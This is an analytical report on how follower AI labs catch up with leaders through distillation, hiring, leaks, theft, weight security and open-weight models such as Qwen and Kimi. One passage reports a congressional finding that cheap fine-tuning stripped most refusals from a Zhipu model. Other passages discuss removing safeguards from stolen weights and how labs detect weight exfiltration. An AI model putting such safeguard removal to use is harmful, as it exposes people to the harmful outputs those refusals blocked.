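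No developer of a flagship model has published a comparison of the model trained with and without leaders' outputs. A follower that did so would have to admit what it had trained on. Anthropic has logs of the exchanges it attributes to each lab, so it could run a version of this comparison by fine-tuning one of Moonshot's older open-weight models on them and reporting the improvement.

The published results closest to answering this question use Qwen2.5-32B. In early 2025, a Stanford-led team made s1 by fine-tuning the chat version on only 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained the pre-trained version using RL with no teacher, and separately fine-tuned the same pre-trained version on examples generated by R1.

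| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own chat version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, plus 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| RL alone, by DeepSeek | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The teams tested their models separately and started from different versions, so small differences mean little. Even so, a thousand answers from a leader helped about as much as DeepSeek's whole RL run, and R1's 800,000 examples helped far more on AIME. The sceptics are wrong for a model of this size, at least if the comparison stops there. A lab could have continued with RL after the fine-tuning, and the experiment does not show how far the model trained without a teacher would then have caught up.

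DeepSeek's larger model gives the opposite result. R1-Zero, trained from DeepSeek's large base model by RL alone, scored 71 percent on AIME and 73 percent on GPQA, according to the January 2025 paper. R1, which got a few thousand written examples first and more training afterwards, scored nine points higher on AIME (80 percent) and about the same on GPQA (72 percent). Millidge relies on this case when he argues that followers could manage without leaders' outputs. Followers' flagship models are closer in size to R1-Zero than to Qwen2.5-32B.

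However, R1-Zero may have learned partly from leaders' outputs. In the version of the paper that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that its base model's web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it denied adding them deliberately. The developers of a recent Microsoft model say it learned to reason without any outside traces, but Millidge doubts this because such traces are now all over the internet. A clean comparison would need a model pre-trained only on text from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but that text would not cover later programming tools and events.

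## What do job moves, leaks and theft carry from lab to lab?

Leaders' outputs probably explain only part of how followers keep up, and better methods probably explain much of the rest. A follower that wants a leader's latest unpublished methods has to hire someone who knows them, overhear them, steal them or rediscover them. Hiring transfers the most knowledge, but it has helped rich Western followers more clearly than Chinese ones, and most recorded job moves are towards the leaders. Publicly known leaks and thefts have given other labs less than one good hire would.

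### What people know that papers leave out

Much of what a skilled engineer knows is tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's word for knowledge that people rely on but have not put into words, and often could not. In an AI lab, this includes knowing which settings work for a training run. There are dozens of them, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the weights and how to mix the sources of text, and good values depend on one another and on the size of the model. Someone who has worked on a large run remembers roughly what the good values are and can often tell from the early charts that a run is going wrong.

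Knowing which ideas failed is worth money too. In the earlier example, a lab that knows one of its ten candidate approaches has worked for a rival can expect to spend about $25 million finding it. Suppose the lab then hires someone from the rival who never worked on the successful approach but remembers that six others failed. Four candidates remain, and the same calculation gives 2.4 tests, or $12 million. Hiring someone who knows which approach worked would cut the cost to one test. Labs can seldom learn about failures from papers, because researchers mostly publish what worked.

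Running a large training job is a skill in itself. Each time Meta's Llama 3 run failed, the engineers had to find the fault and restart from a saved copy without losing much work.

The sociologist Harry Collins showed in 1974 how much copying a technology can depend on personal contact. He studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. The design was in print, but no laboratory built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all dealt with people who already had one. AI should be easier to copy, because one lab can run another's code unchanged and read a model's design from its files. But the leading labs publish neither the code nor the files, so their former staff are often the best source on both.

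The knowledge that hires bring goes out of date at different speeds. An engineer who left a leading lab before it began large-scale RL learned nothing about it there, so a follower that relies on hires for new methods needs new hires regularly. Knowing how to keep thousands of chips working together stays useful for longer.

### Who moves where

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies.

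| Lab | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

In the spring of 2023, DeepMind was hiring 12 people for each one who left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, both leaders, while 21 percent went to Meta, the largest American follower. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research hires fell from 49 percent to 18.6 percent in three years. Anthropic and the French follower Mistral gained the most share.

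A lab can hire many more people than it loses and still lose a lot of people. If a lab with 100 researchers grows by 97 in a year and hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, about 21 have left. The same calculation gives about 7 for Anthropic. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they fit fairly well with data from the venture capital firm SignalFire that Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had kept 67 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and Anthropic 80 percent. Even Anthropic had lost one in five recent hires, and a rival may need only one person to learn a method.

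These moves favor the leaders. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Leaders also pay more. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Followers hire from leaders, but they also lose people to them, and those people take the followers' methods with them.

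Zeki's count leaves out managers and executives, who may know the most about a lab's plans. It also covers only ten companies, so someone who leaves for a start-up appears only as a departure.

### From the United States to China

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many researchers leave the United States for China, though people often cite it as evidence that America is losing its researchers to China.

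The chart behind it, in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026), shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so the United States still gained slightly more people than it lost. A net flow of 26 could mean 26 arrivals and no departures, or 1,026 arrivals and 1,000 departures. The data come from Zeki, which identifies researchers only outside China, so someone who left Google for ByteDance might not be recorded properly.

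A more useful study, published by the Hoover Institution in April 2025 and summarized by Rogelberg, traced the researchers behind DeepSeek's five foundational papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had studied at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. The study calls this a one-way transfer of knowledge. But American universities mostly teach published science, which students in Beijing can also read. A count of former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic employees at Chinese labs would be much better evidence of dependence, but nobody seems to have published one.

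The best-known moves involve a few senior people. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance in early 2025, after 17 years at Google, to lead basic research on its models. Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, worked at Google's and Facebook's laboratories while earning a doctorate in the United States, but several years before ChatGPT. The Hoover study suggests that such hires are not essential, since DeepSeek came closest to o1 within months and nearly all of the staff in the study came from Chinese universities and laboratories.

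### Did the hires bring the advances?

Several labs advanced soon after well-known researchers joined or founded them, most strikingly Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Two years later Anthropic was selling a competitor to ChatGPT, and by December 2026 it had the top model on Artificial Analysis's index.

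Arthur Mensch, a co-author of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, founded Mistral in April 2023 with two researchers who had worked on Meta's Llama. Five months later Mistral released a 7-billion-weight model that beat the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. A new company could hardly have learned to do that from scratch in five months, so the release is good evidence that the founders brought useful know-how. But their know-how did not take Mistral to the frontier. Its best model in May 2025 was about seven months behind.

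Meta hired people from every leading lab in the summer of 2025. Its models had been five to ten months behind the frontier that April and were about two months behind a year later.

ByteDance had the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, about a year after it hired Wu. It is also the only main Chinese follower that the American agencies did not accuse of distillation, so hired expertise may have given ByteDance some of the help that others got from Claude's outputs.

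None of this shows that the hires caused the advances, because other things changed at the same time. Meta spent over $70 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, and ByteDance has far more money for chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot. Good researchers also prefer employers that already have chips and good prospects, so a lab that is about to advance will find it easier to hire. People also remember hires better when a success followed. In 2022 former Google and OpenAI researchers, including two who had co-written the Transformer paper, founded Adept, and a co-founder of DeepMind started Inflection. By the end of 2024 Amazon had hired much of Adept's team, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's, and neither start-up was still competing to build the best general models. Hiring Yao has not yet put Tencent among the leading Chinese labs.

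Departures are weak evidence too, because a lab can keep using a method after its inventor leaves. Google lost several of its best-known researchers in the summer of 2026, but in December its Gemini 4 Neon still tied with OpenAI's best model on Artificial Analysis's index. Hiring therefore spreads knowledge to the new lab more than it removes it from the old one.

The cases suggest that expertise counts for most when a lab also has plenty of compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the same argument with a model of AI research. In the model, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers, all as good as the best people alive, speeds up progress only 25 times, because the researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments. If this modeled result is even roughly right, a follower short of chips would gain much less from a few star hires than Meta did. It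 might still gain a lot from one person who knows which experiments it can skip, since that saves chips.

### Why leaders cannot hold on to their staff

Many employers outside California use non-compete agreements, in which staff promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, has treated such promises as void since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states.

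In some states, an employer can try to stop a former employee from taking a similar job at a rival by arguing that the employee will inevitably use its secrets there. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California's courts reject this argument because it would turn an ordinary contract into a non-compete. An employer there has to show that someone improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret. Staff may not take files to a new job, but they can use their general skill and their sense of what is worth trying.

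Rules on job moves are stricter elsewhere. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain to stay away from competitors for up to a year. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. A year is longer than most estimates of the followers' lag. If a researcher had to wait a year to start work at a follower six months behind, the follower would probably have already matched the abilities the researcher helped build. It could still learn about the leader's engineering practices and plans for later models from the researcher.

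Without non-competes, labs compete for researchers with money. In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match them, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. In 2026 most of the moves were out of Google. In June Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left within a day of each other, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, founded a start-up with three senior colleagues. Nolan also lists David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project and whose new London company raised $1.1 billion in its first round. The moves to OpenAI and Anthropic took know-how from one leader to another, so they don't directly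 help the followers, but the start-ups may become followers themselves.

### Talk, suppliers and accidents

Researchers at rival labs often know each other from university or earlier jobs, and they talk. Epoch AI lists gossip among the ways that methods spread. The AI Futures Project thinks that nearly everyone takes everyone else's algorithmic ideas, partly by hiring rivals' researchers and questioning them about technical secrets, and that this is why the large companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Neither counts how often this happens, which would be hard to do because a hint such as "it works if you score only the final answer" takes seconds to pass on and leaves no record.

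Suppliers are an easier channel to observe. Scale, Surge and Mercor, the companies that hire experts to write training examples, work for several labs at once. Their instructions to the experts can show what a lab is training its model to do and how it scores the results. OpenAI and Google evidently think this matters, because they moved to reduce their work with Scale after Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025. The same month, Business Insider found that Scale had left confidential documents from its projects for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Some of them set out what Google considered wrong with its chatbot and how contractors should fix it. A follower with such a document would learn where to direct its own data work, but it would still have to produce the data.

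In 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the full source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, as Graylin notes. That code governs how Claude reads files, runs commands and keeps track of a long task. It would help a rival build a similar product, but it doesn't include the model's weights or the way Anthropic trained them. Graylin also mentions reports that unauthorized people got access to Mythos Preview. Such access would let them collect the model's answers, as any paying customer of an ordinary model can, but not copy the model.

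The model weights that have leaked so far came from follower labs. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. In both cases the developer had given copies of the weights to outsiders, which the leading labs avoid doing with their best models.

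### Stolen methods

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and then he started founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

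In August the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received one year less a day, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing his conviction, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), covering five entities (Hess, *US sanctions five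 Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The documents Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from other companies' chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would help a rival get more out of a data center, but they did not explain how to train a better model. Much of the material also concerned chips that Google designs for itself, which a start-up in China could not buy or easily have made.

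In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging, where staff were discussing how they developed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from The New York Times. A similar theft in the past year could still be secret.

American labs also accuse each other. xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It accused one engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to a personal device. xAI won an order keeping Li out of OpenAI until Li had deleted the material, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The withdrawal hurt xAI's larger case, because OpenAI could not have used what Li took if Li never worked there.

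Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend it. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin also held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A lab in California may therefore ask a new hire what their last team did, and its rivals will struggle to prove that it learned anything secret.

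Even a plaintiff who could prove a transfer would struggle to prove that the rival used the secret. Nobody can tell from a finished model which training method produced an ability. Beck Reed Riden suggests using speed as evidence. In a 2019 case between two self-driving car companies, the court accepted an expert's opinion that the defendant could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after an employee left the plaintiff. But AI labs often reproduce each other's results within months, as DeepSeek did with o1, so a court that treated speed as proof of theft would wrongly find against many honest followers. Knowledge of what failed is even harder to trace, because skipping an experiment leaves no evidence.

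The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much time a thorough theft of methods can save. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy four years later. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved it one or two years, but argues that its pace depended mostly on the supply of uranium. A follower lab with stolen training methods but few chips would be similarly limited by its supply of chips.

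### Stolen weights

A follower with a leader's weights could run the model for its own customers or researchers, remove the safeguards and train it further. It could also compute the model's probabilities for any text, which would allow the kinds of distillation that a paid interface rules out. For that one model, the follower's lag would fall to the time the theft took.

A follower that stole a leader's weights would not learn how to make the next model, because weights do not include the training data, the RL tasks or the record of failed experiments. It would also need enough chips to run the model, which Chinese labs struggle to get. The stolen model would be out of date within months if the leaders kept advancing, but if they paused, it would match the best in the world until they resumed.

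Weights are easier to protect than methods because the files are so large. Suppose a model takes up three terabytes and the lab limits data leaving its secure servers to one megabyte a second. Copying the weights would take 35 days of continuous traffic, which the lab has a good chance of noticing. Copying two thousand pages of notes on methods, about six megabytes of plain text, would take six seconds. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data this way. Such limits do not stop someone from carrying off a disk, or protect against weaknesses at the cloud companies that store copies of the weights.

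*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, sets out five levels of protection, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | routine operations by leading cyber powers |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

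RAND advises labs to keep few copies of the weights, limit how many people and programs can access them, and plan for dishonest staff. It judged that reaching security level 5 would take years and need help from governments. Anthropic said its stricter 2025 security standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. So labs are least able to stop the thieves who have the most reason to keep a successful theft secret.

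No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading lab's best closed models. There may have been no such theft, but a state that had stolen the weights would probably not release them, and a lab that discovered the theft might not announce it. The followers' public models were evidently not built from stolen weights of the newest leading models, because a company that had those weights could have offered a model of equal ability, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models in cyber ability.

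### What a leader can close

| Channel | What reaches the follower | How soon it can help | Can the leader close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | settings, failed ideas, engineering skill | weeks to months | not in California; elsewhere non-competes delay it |
| Talk | hints about what works | days | hardly |
| Shared suppliers | what a lab trains for and how it scores answers | weeks to months | mostly, by working with exclusive suppliers or its own staff |
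| Accidental release | whatever the file contains | days | only by preventing mistakes |
| Stolen documents or code | exact details, often specific to the leader's systems | months | partly, by watching its own staff |
| Stolen weights | one finished model | days, given enough chips | probably against criminals, not against the strongest states |

Only stolen weights would let a follower match a leader within days. The other channels help the follower with its next training run, which it still has to pay for.

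Trying to stop knowledge from leaving through a lab's staff can also harm the lab. The AI Futures Project argues that a lab could isolate its researchers on a secure base and take away their phones, but many would quit and research would slow. DeepMind may already have had a mild version of this problem. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter rules on publishing, and a former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab ended up building products. Current and former staff also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public, so the publishing rules may have played only a small part. If the rules did drive researchers away, they kept DeepMind's papers from competitors but also sent those competitors some of the people who could have written them.

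## How much do followers build on models that others have released?

Followers build heavily on released models, but most of those models come from other followers. The leading labs do not release the weights of their best models, so the strongest weights that anyone can download always lag somewhat behind them. Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open-weight models, puts the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) ("Hugging Face's latest report: Chinese models lead open-source AI worldwide"). In 2023 Chinese labs took designs, and sometimes weights, from Meta, but American companies now take most of theirs from China.

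### What a download contains

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished result of a pre-training run, while a customer of a paid interface gets answers. They can do everything with the weights that a thief could do with a leader's stolen ones, including training the model further and computing its output probabilities for distillation. OpenAI and Google have sold fine-tuning of some of their models, but customers never receive the adjusted weights.

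Developers can't take back weights that others have downloaded. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off in June 2026, but a company with a copy of Kimi K2.5 could keep using it even if Moonshot shut down.

### How much compute it saves

Thinking Machines pre-trained its open-weight model Inkling, which has 41 billion active weights, on 45 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so pre-training Inkling took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations (6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion).

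The table assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It compares the pre-training run with two ways of adapting the resulting model. One is further pre-training on a trillion tokens of specialist text. The other is fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for the small models it distilled from R1.

| Job | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
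|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training from scratch | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 million | $15 million |
| Further pre-training | 1 trillion | 2.5 × 10^23 | 171,000 | $340,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 4 billion | 9.8 × 10^20 | 680 | $1,400 |

The first job would take 10,000 chips about a month, and the last would take 100 chips about seven hours. The real difference is larger, because a lab also pays for the experiments and failed runs that come before a successful pre-training run.

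Some useful changes need even less. Thinking Machines had Inkling write and run a job to fine-tune itself to answer without the letter "e", which took about 27 minutes. A more harmful change, described in a congressional investigation that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes, cost an estimated $4,400. It cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest open model refused harmful requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

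### From Llama to Qwen

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, and within weeks Stanford researchers had fine-tuned its smallest version to make Alpaca. Other labs copied only the design, so they avoided many experiments but still had to pre-train their own models. Alibaba and DeepSeek both wrote in the papers on their first language models that they had followed Llama's design.

People often confuse borrowing a model's design with building on its trained weights, as they did with 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In November 2023 it released Yi-34B, which for a time topped Hugging Face's ranking of pre-trained models. A developer then noticed that the model used the design of Meta's Llama, with two parts renamed. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and restored the original names. It had used Meta's design but trained its own weights from scratch.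 Meta had assembled that design largely from published parts, including a way of encoding word positions that came from a Chinese team.

Meta was a follower at the time, since none of its models led the field. So even in the years when weights and designs went from America to China, they did not come from the leading labs.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face from late 2023. They counted derivatives, meaning models made by training a released model further. In January 2024, 58 percent of new derivatives started from European models, nearly all of them Mistral's. Llama 3 then put Meta in the lead, with 44 percent in August 2024. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. The Decoder reports a similar trend from a Stanford analysis, in which 63 percent of the fine-tuned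 models uploaded in September 2025 started from Chinese ones.

eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* and Constellation Research report Hugging Face's own figures, published in August 2026.

| Measure | Meta | Alibaba's Qwen | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 11% | 69% | Lambert and Brand |
| All downloads up to September 2025 | 324 million | 325 million | Lambert and Brand |
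| All downloads up to March 2026 | 476 million | 942 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads, January to July 2026 | 227 million | 2,045 million | Hugging Face |
| Derivatives by August 2026 | about 58,000 | 151,448 | Hugging Face |

The download figures are inconsistent because Lambert and Brand leave out many of the smaller and more specialized models. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). That is about twice Hugging Face's count and probably includes derivatives on other websites.

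Large download totals like these are weak evidence of which labs depend on Qwen. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests add to the total, while a company that copies a model once and uses it for a year adds only one. Tiny models, with fewer than a billion weights, also account for 83 percent of downloads of models whose size is known, while models with more than 100 billion weights account for 1 percent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("Over the past seven months, American open models 'copied homework' from China").

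The large models are better evidence, since a follower needs one to approach the frontier. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were versions of Chinese models, 华尔街见闻 reports. Hugging Face names only a few original ones, mainly Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. However, the versions include many copies of very large models that AMD had only converted to run well on its chips, which adds no ability.

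### Three companies in a congressional report

In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers. One handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models to real use, which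 it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

Airbnb and DoorDash do not compete to build the best models, so their use of Qwen shows that Chinese models are cheap and good, not that American labs need them. But Anysphere sells its own model, which competes with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Cursor improves on its base

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer found an identifier for Kimi K2.5 in the software's replies, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was "a miss", eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot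 congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting firm, Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several open models on their knowledge of code and their speed, and chose Kimi K2.5. It continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then ran RL on programming tasks inside a copy of Cursor's own product, so that the model practiced with the same tools it would later use for customers.

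The resulting model beat Kimi K2.5 at programming. The table gives the scores from Cursor's own runs, with the scores published by each model's developer in brackets.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 66.5 (75.1) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work sessions. Its tasks have short, vague instructions, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. They are also the tasks most like Composer 2's training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Composer 2 scored less than a point higher than Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. Cursor reported results only for programming, so Composer 2 may be worse than Kimi K2.5 at other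 things.

This gain took a lot of training compute. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and that Cursor supplied the rest, Particle.news reports. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. If Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right, Cursor used a little over three quarters of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. For Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same base and released in May, Cursor supplied 85 percent of the compute, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*.

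If Cursor had also had to pay for the pre-training, its compute bill would have been a third higher for Composer 2 and 18 percent higher for Composer 2.5. The more RL a company does, the smaller the share of compute it saves by downloading a model. Robinson had a reason to play down Kimi's contribution, since Cursor had just been caught not mentioning it. But his figure fits the general growth of RL, and it means a rich follower could do its own pre-training if it had to.

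Starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor more time than compute. Cursor had a competitive product less than two months after Moonshot released the model in late January. Composer 2 was Cursor's first attempt at continuing a model's pre-training, so Cursor would probably have needed much longer to do a whole pre-training run well.

### Inkling learns from Kimi

Thinking Machines took less from Chinese labs. It pre-trained Inkling from scratch and released the weights in July 2026. It used Kimi K2.5 and other open models only to write the examples for the first round of fine-tuning, which took a small fraction of the compute. This is the "cold-start" use of outputs that Beren Millidge described. Most of the post-training compute went into RL, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

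Inkling also takes part of its design from a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3. Like DeepSeek-R1, it uses only some of its weights for any one token, and it does this in largely the same way as DeepSeek-V3.

Thinking Machines published scores for Inkling and Kimi K2.5 side by side. Inkling was ahead on Terminal-Bench (63.8 percent to 51.3) and on a test of office work (1,238 points to 1,009), about level on graduate-level science questions, and behind on a very hard general exam that allows tools (46.0 percent to 50.2). Inkling therefore roughly matched or beat one of its teacher models, but that model was already half a year old. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released a month before Inkling, beat Inkling on nearly all the reasoning and programming tests.

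American labs have a legal reason to learn from the Chinese model Kimi rather than from Claude. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western lab may lawfully train on Kimi's outputs, while the leading American labs forbid the equivalent use of theirs. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in Reflection, an American company building open models, says that Chinese labs extract abilities from American models without permission and pass them on to Western companies by publishing open weights.

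If Anthropic's allegations against Moonshot are right, some of Claude's ability may have reached Inkling this way without Thinking Machines breaking any rule. Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much. Even Sequoia attributes the Chinese lead in open models only partly to distillation, and also credits Chinese labs' researchers, compute and pre-trained models. This indirect route still matters when estimating how much followers depend on leaders, because a lab can depend on a leader's model it has never used.

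### What the weights do not give

A follower that builds on someone else's weights has to accept the owner's terms. Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2 but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and it forbade anyone to use the model's outputs to improve a rival language model. Kimi K2.5's license requires large commercial products to display its name. The House chairmen note that newer Chinese licenses require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms are hard to enforce because a developer often cannot tell who is using a model that thousands of companies have copied. Outsiders learned which model Cursor had built Composer 2 on only because Cursor had left an identifier in its software.

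The base also limits how good the derivative can become. Cursor's researchers tested part of this by giving copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of further pre-training, then putting each copy through the same RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored higher after RL. So RL does not make up for a weak start, and a company whose base is a generation old begins each round of RL at a disadvantage. The company can't easily enlarge the model either. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, and Cursor thinks that proprietary models of comparable ability are probably larger.

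Cursor had not reached that limit by May, though. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, which uses the same base model as its predecessor, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

The most important thing missing from released models is the information needed to train the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source software, asks for. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo and a Swiss public model, are exceptions. In *Two Loops* (2026), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that Chinese labs' openness about their models helps them improve on one another's work faster. But papers and weights don't include the training data, and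 a company that only adapts other people's models gets no practice in pre-training one.

### When a releaser stops

Meta, once the main supplier of open models, made its last big open release, Llama 4, in April 2025, and a year later it did not release the weights of Muse Spark. Developers had started leaving Llama well before that. Its share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, and Qwen overtook it in total downloads in September 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, Llama handled 37 percent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked in January 2025 and none a year later. About one new derivative in ten still started from Llama in early 2026, since the files remain available. Users mostly left because better models had appeared, and switching was easy.

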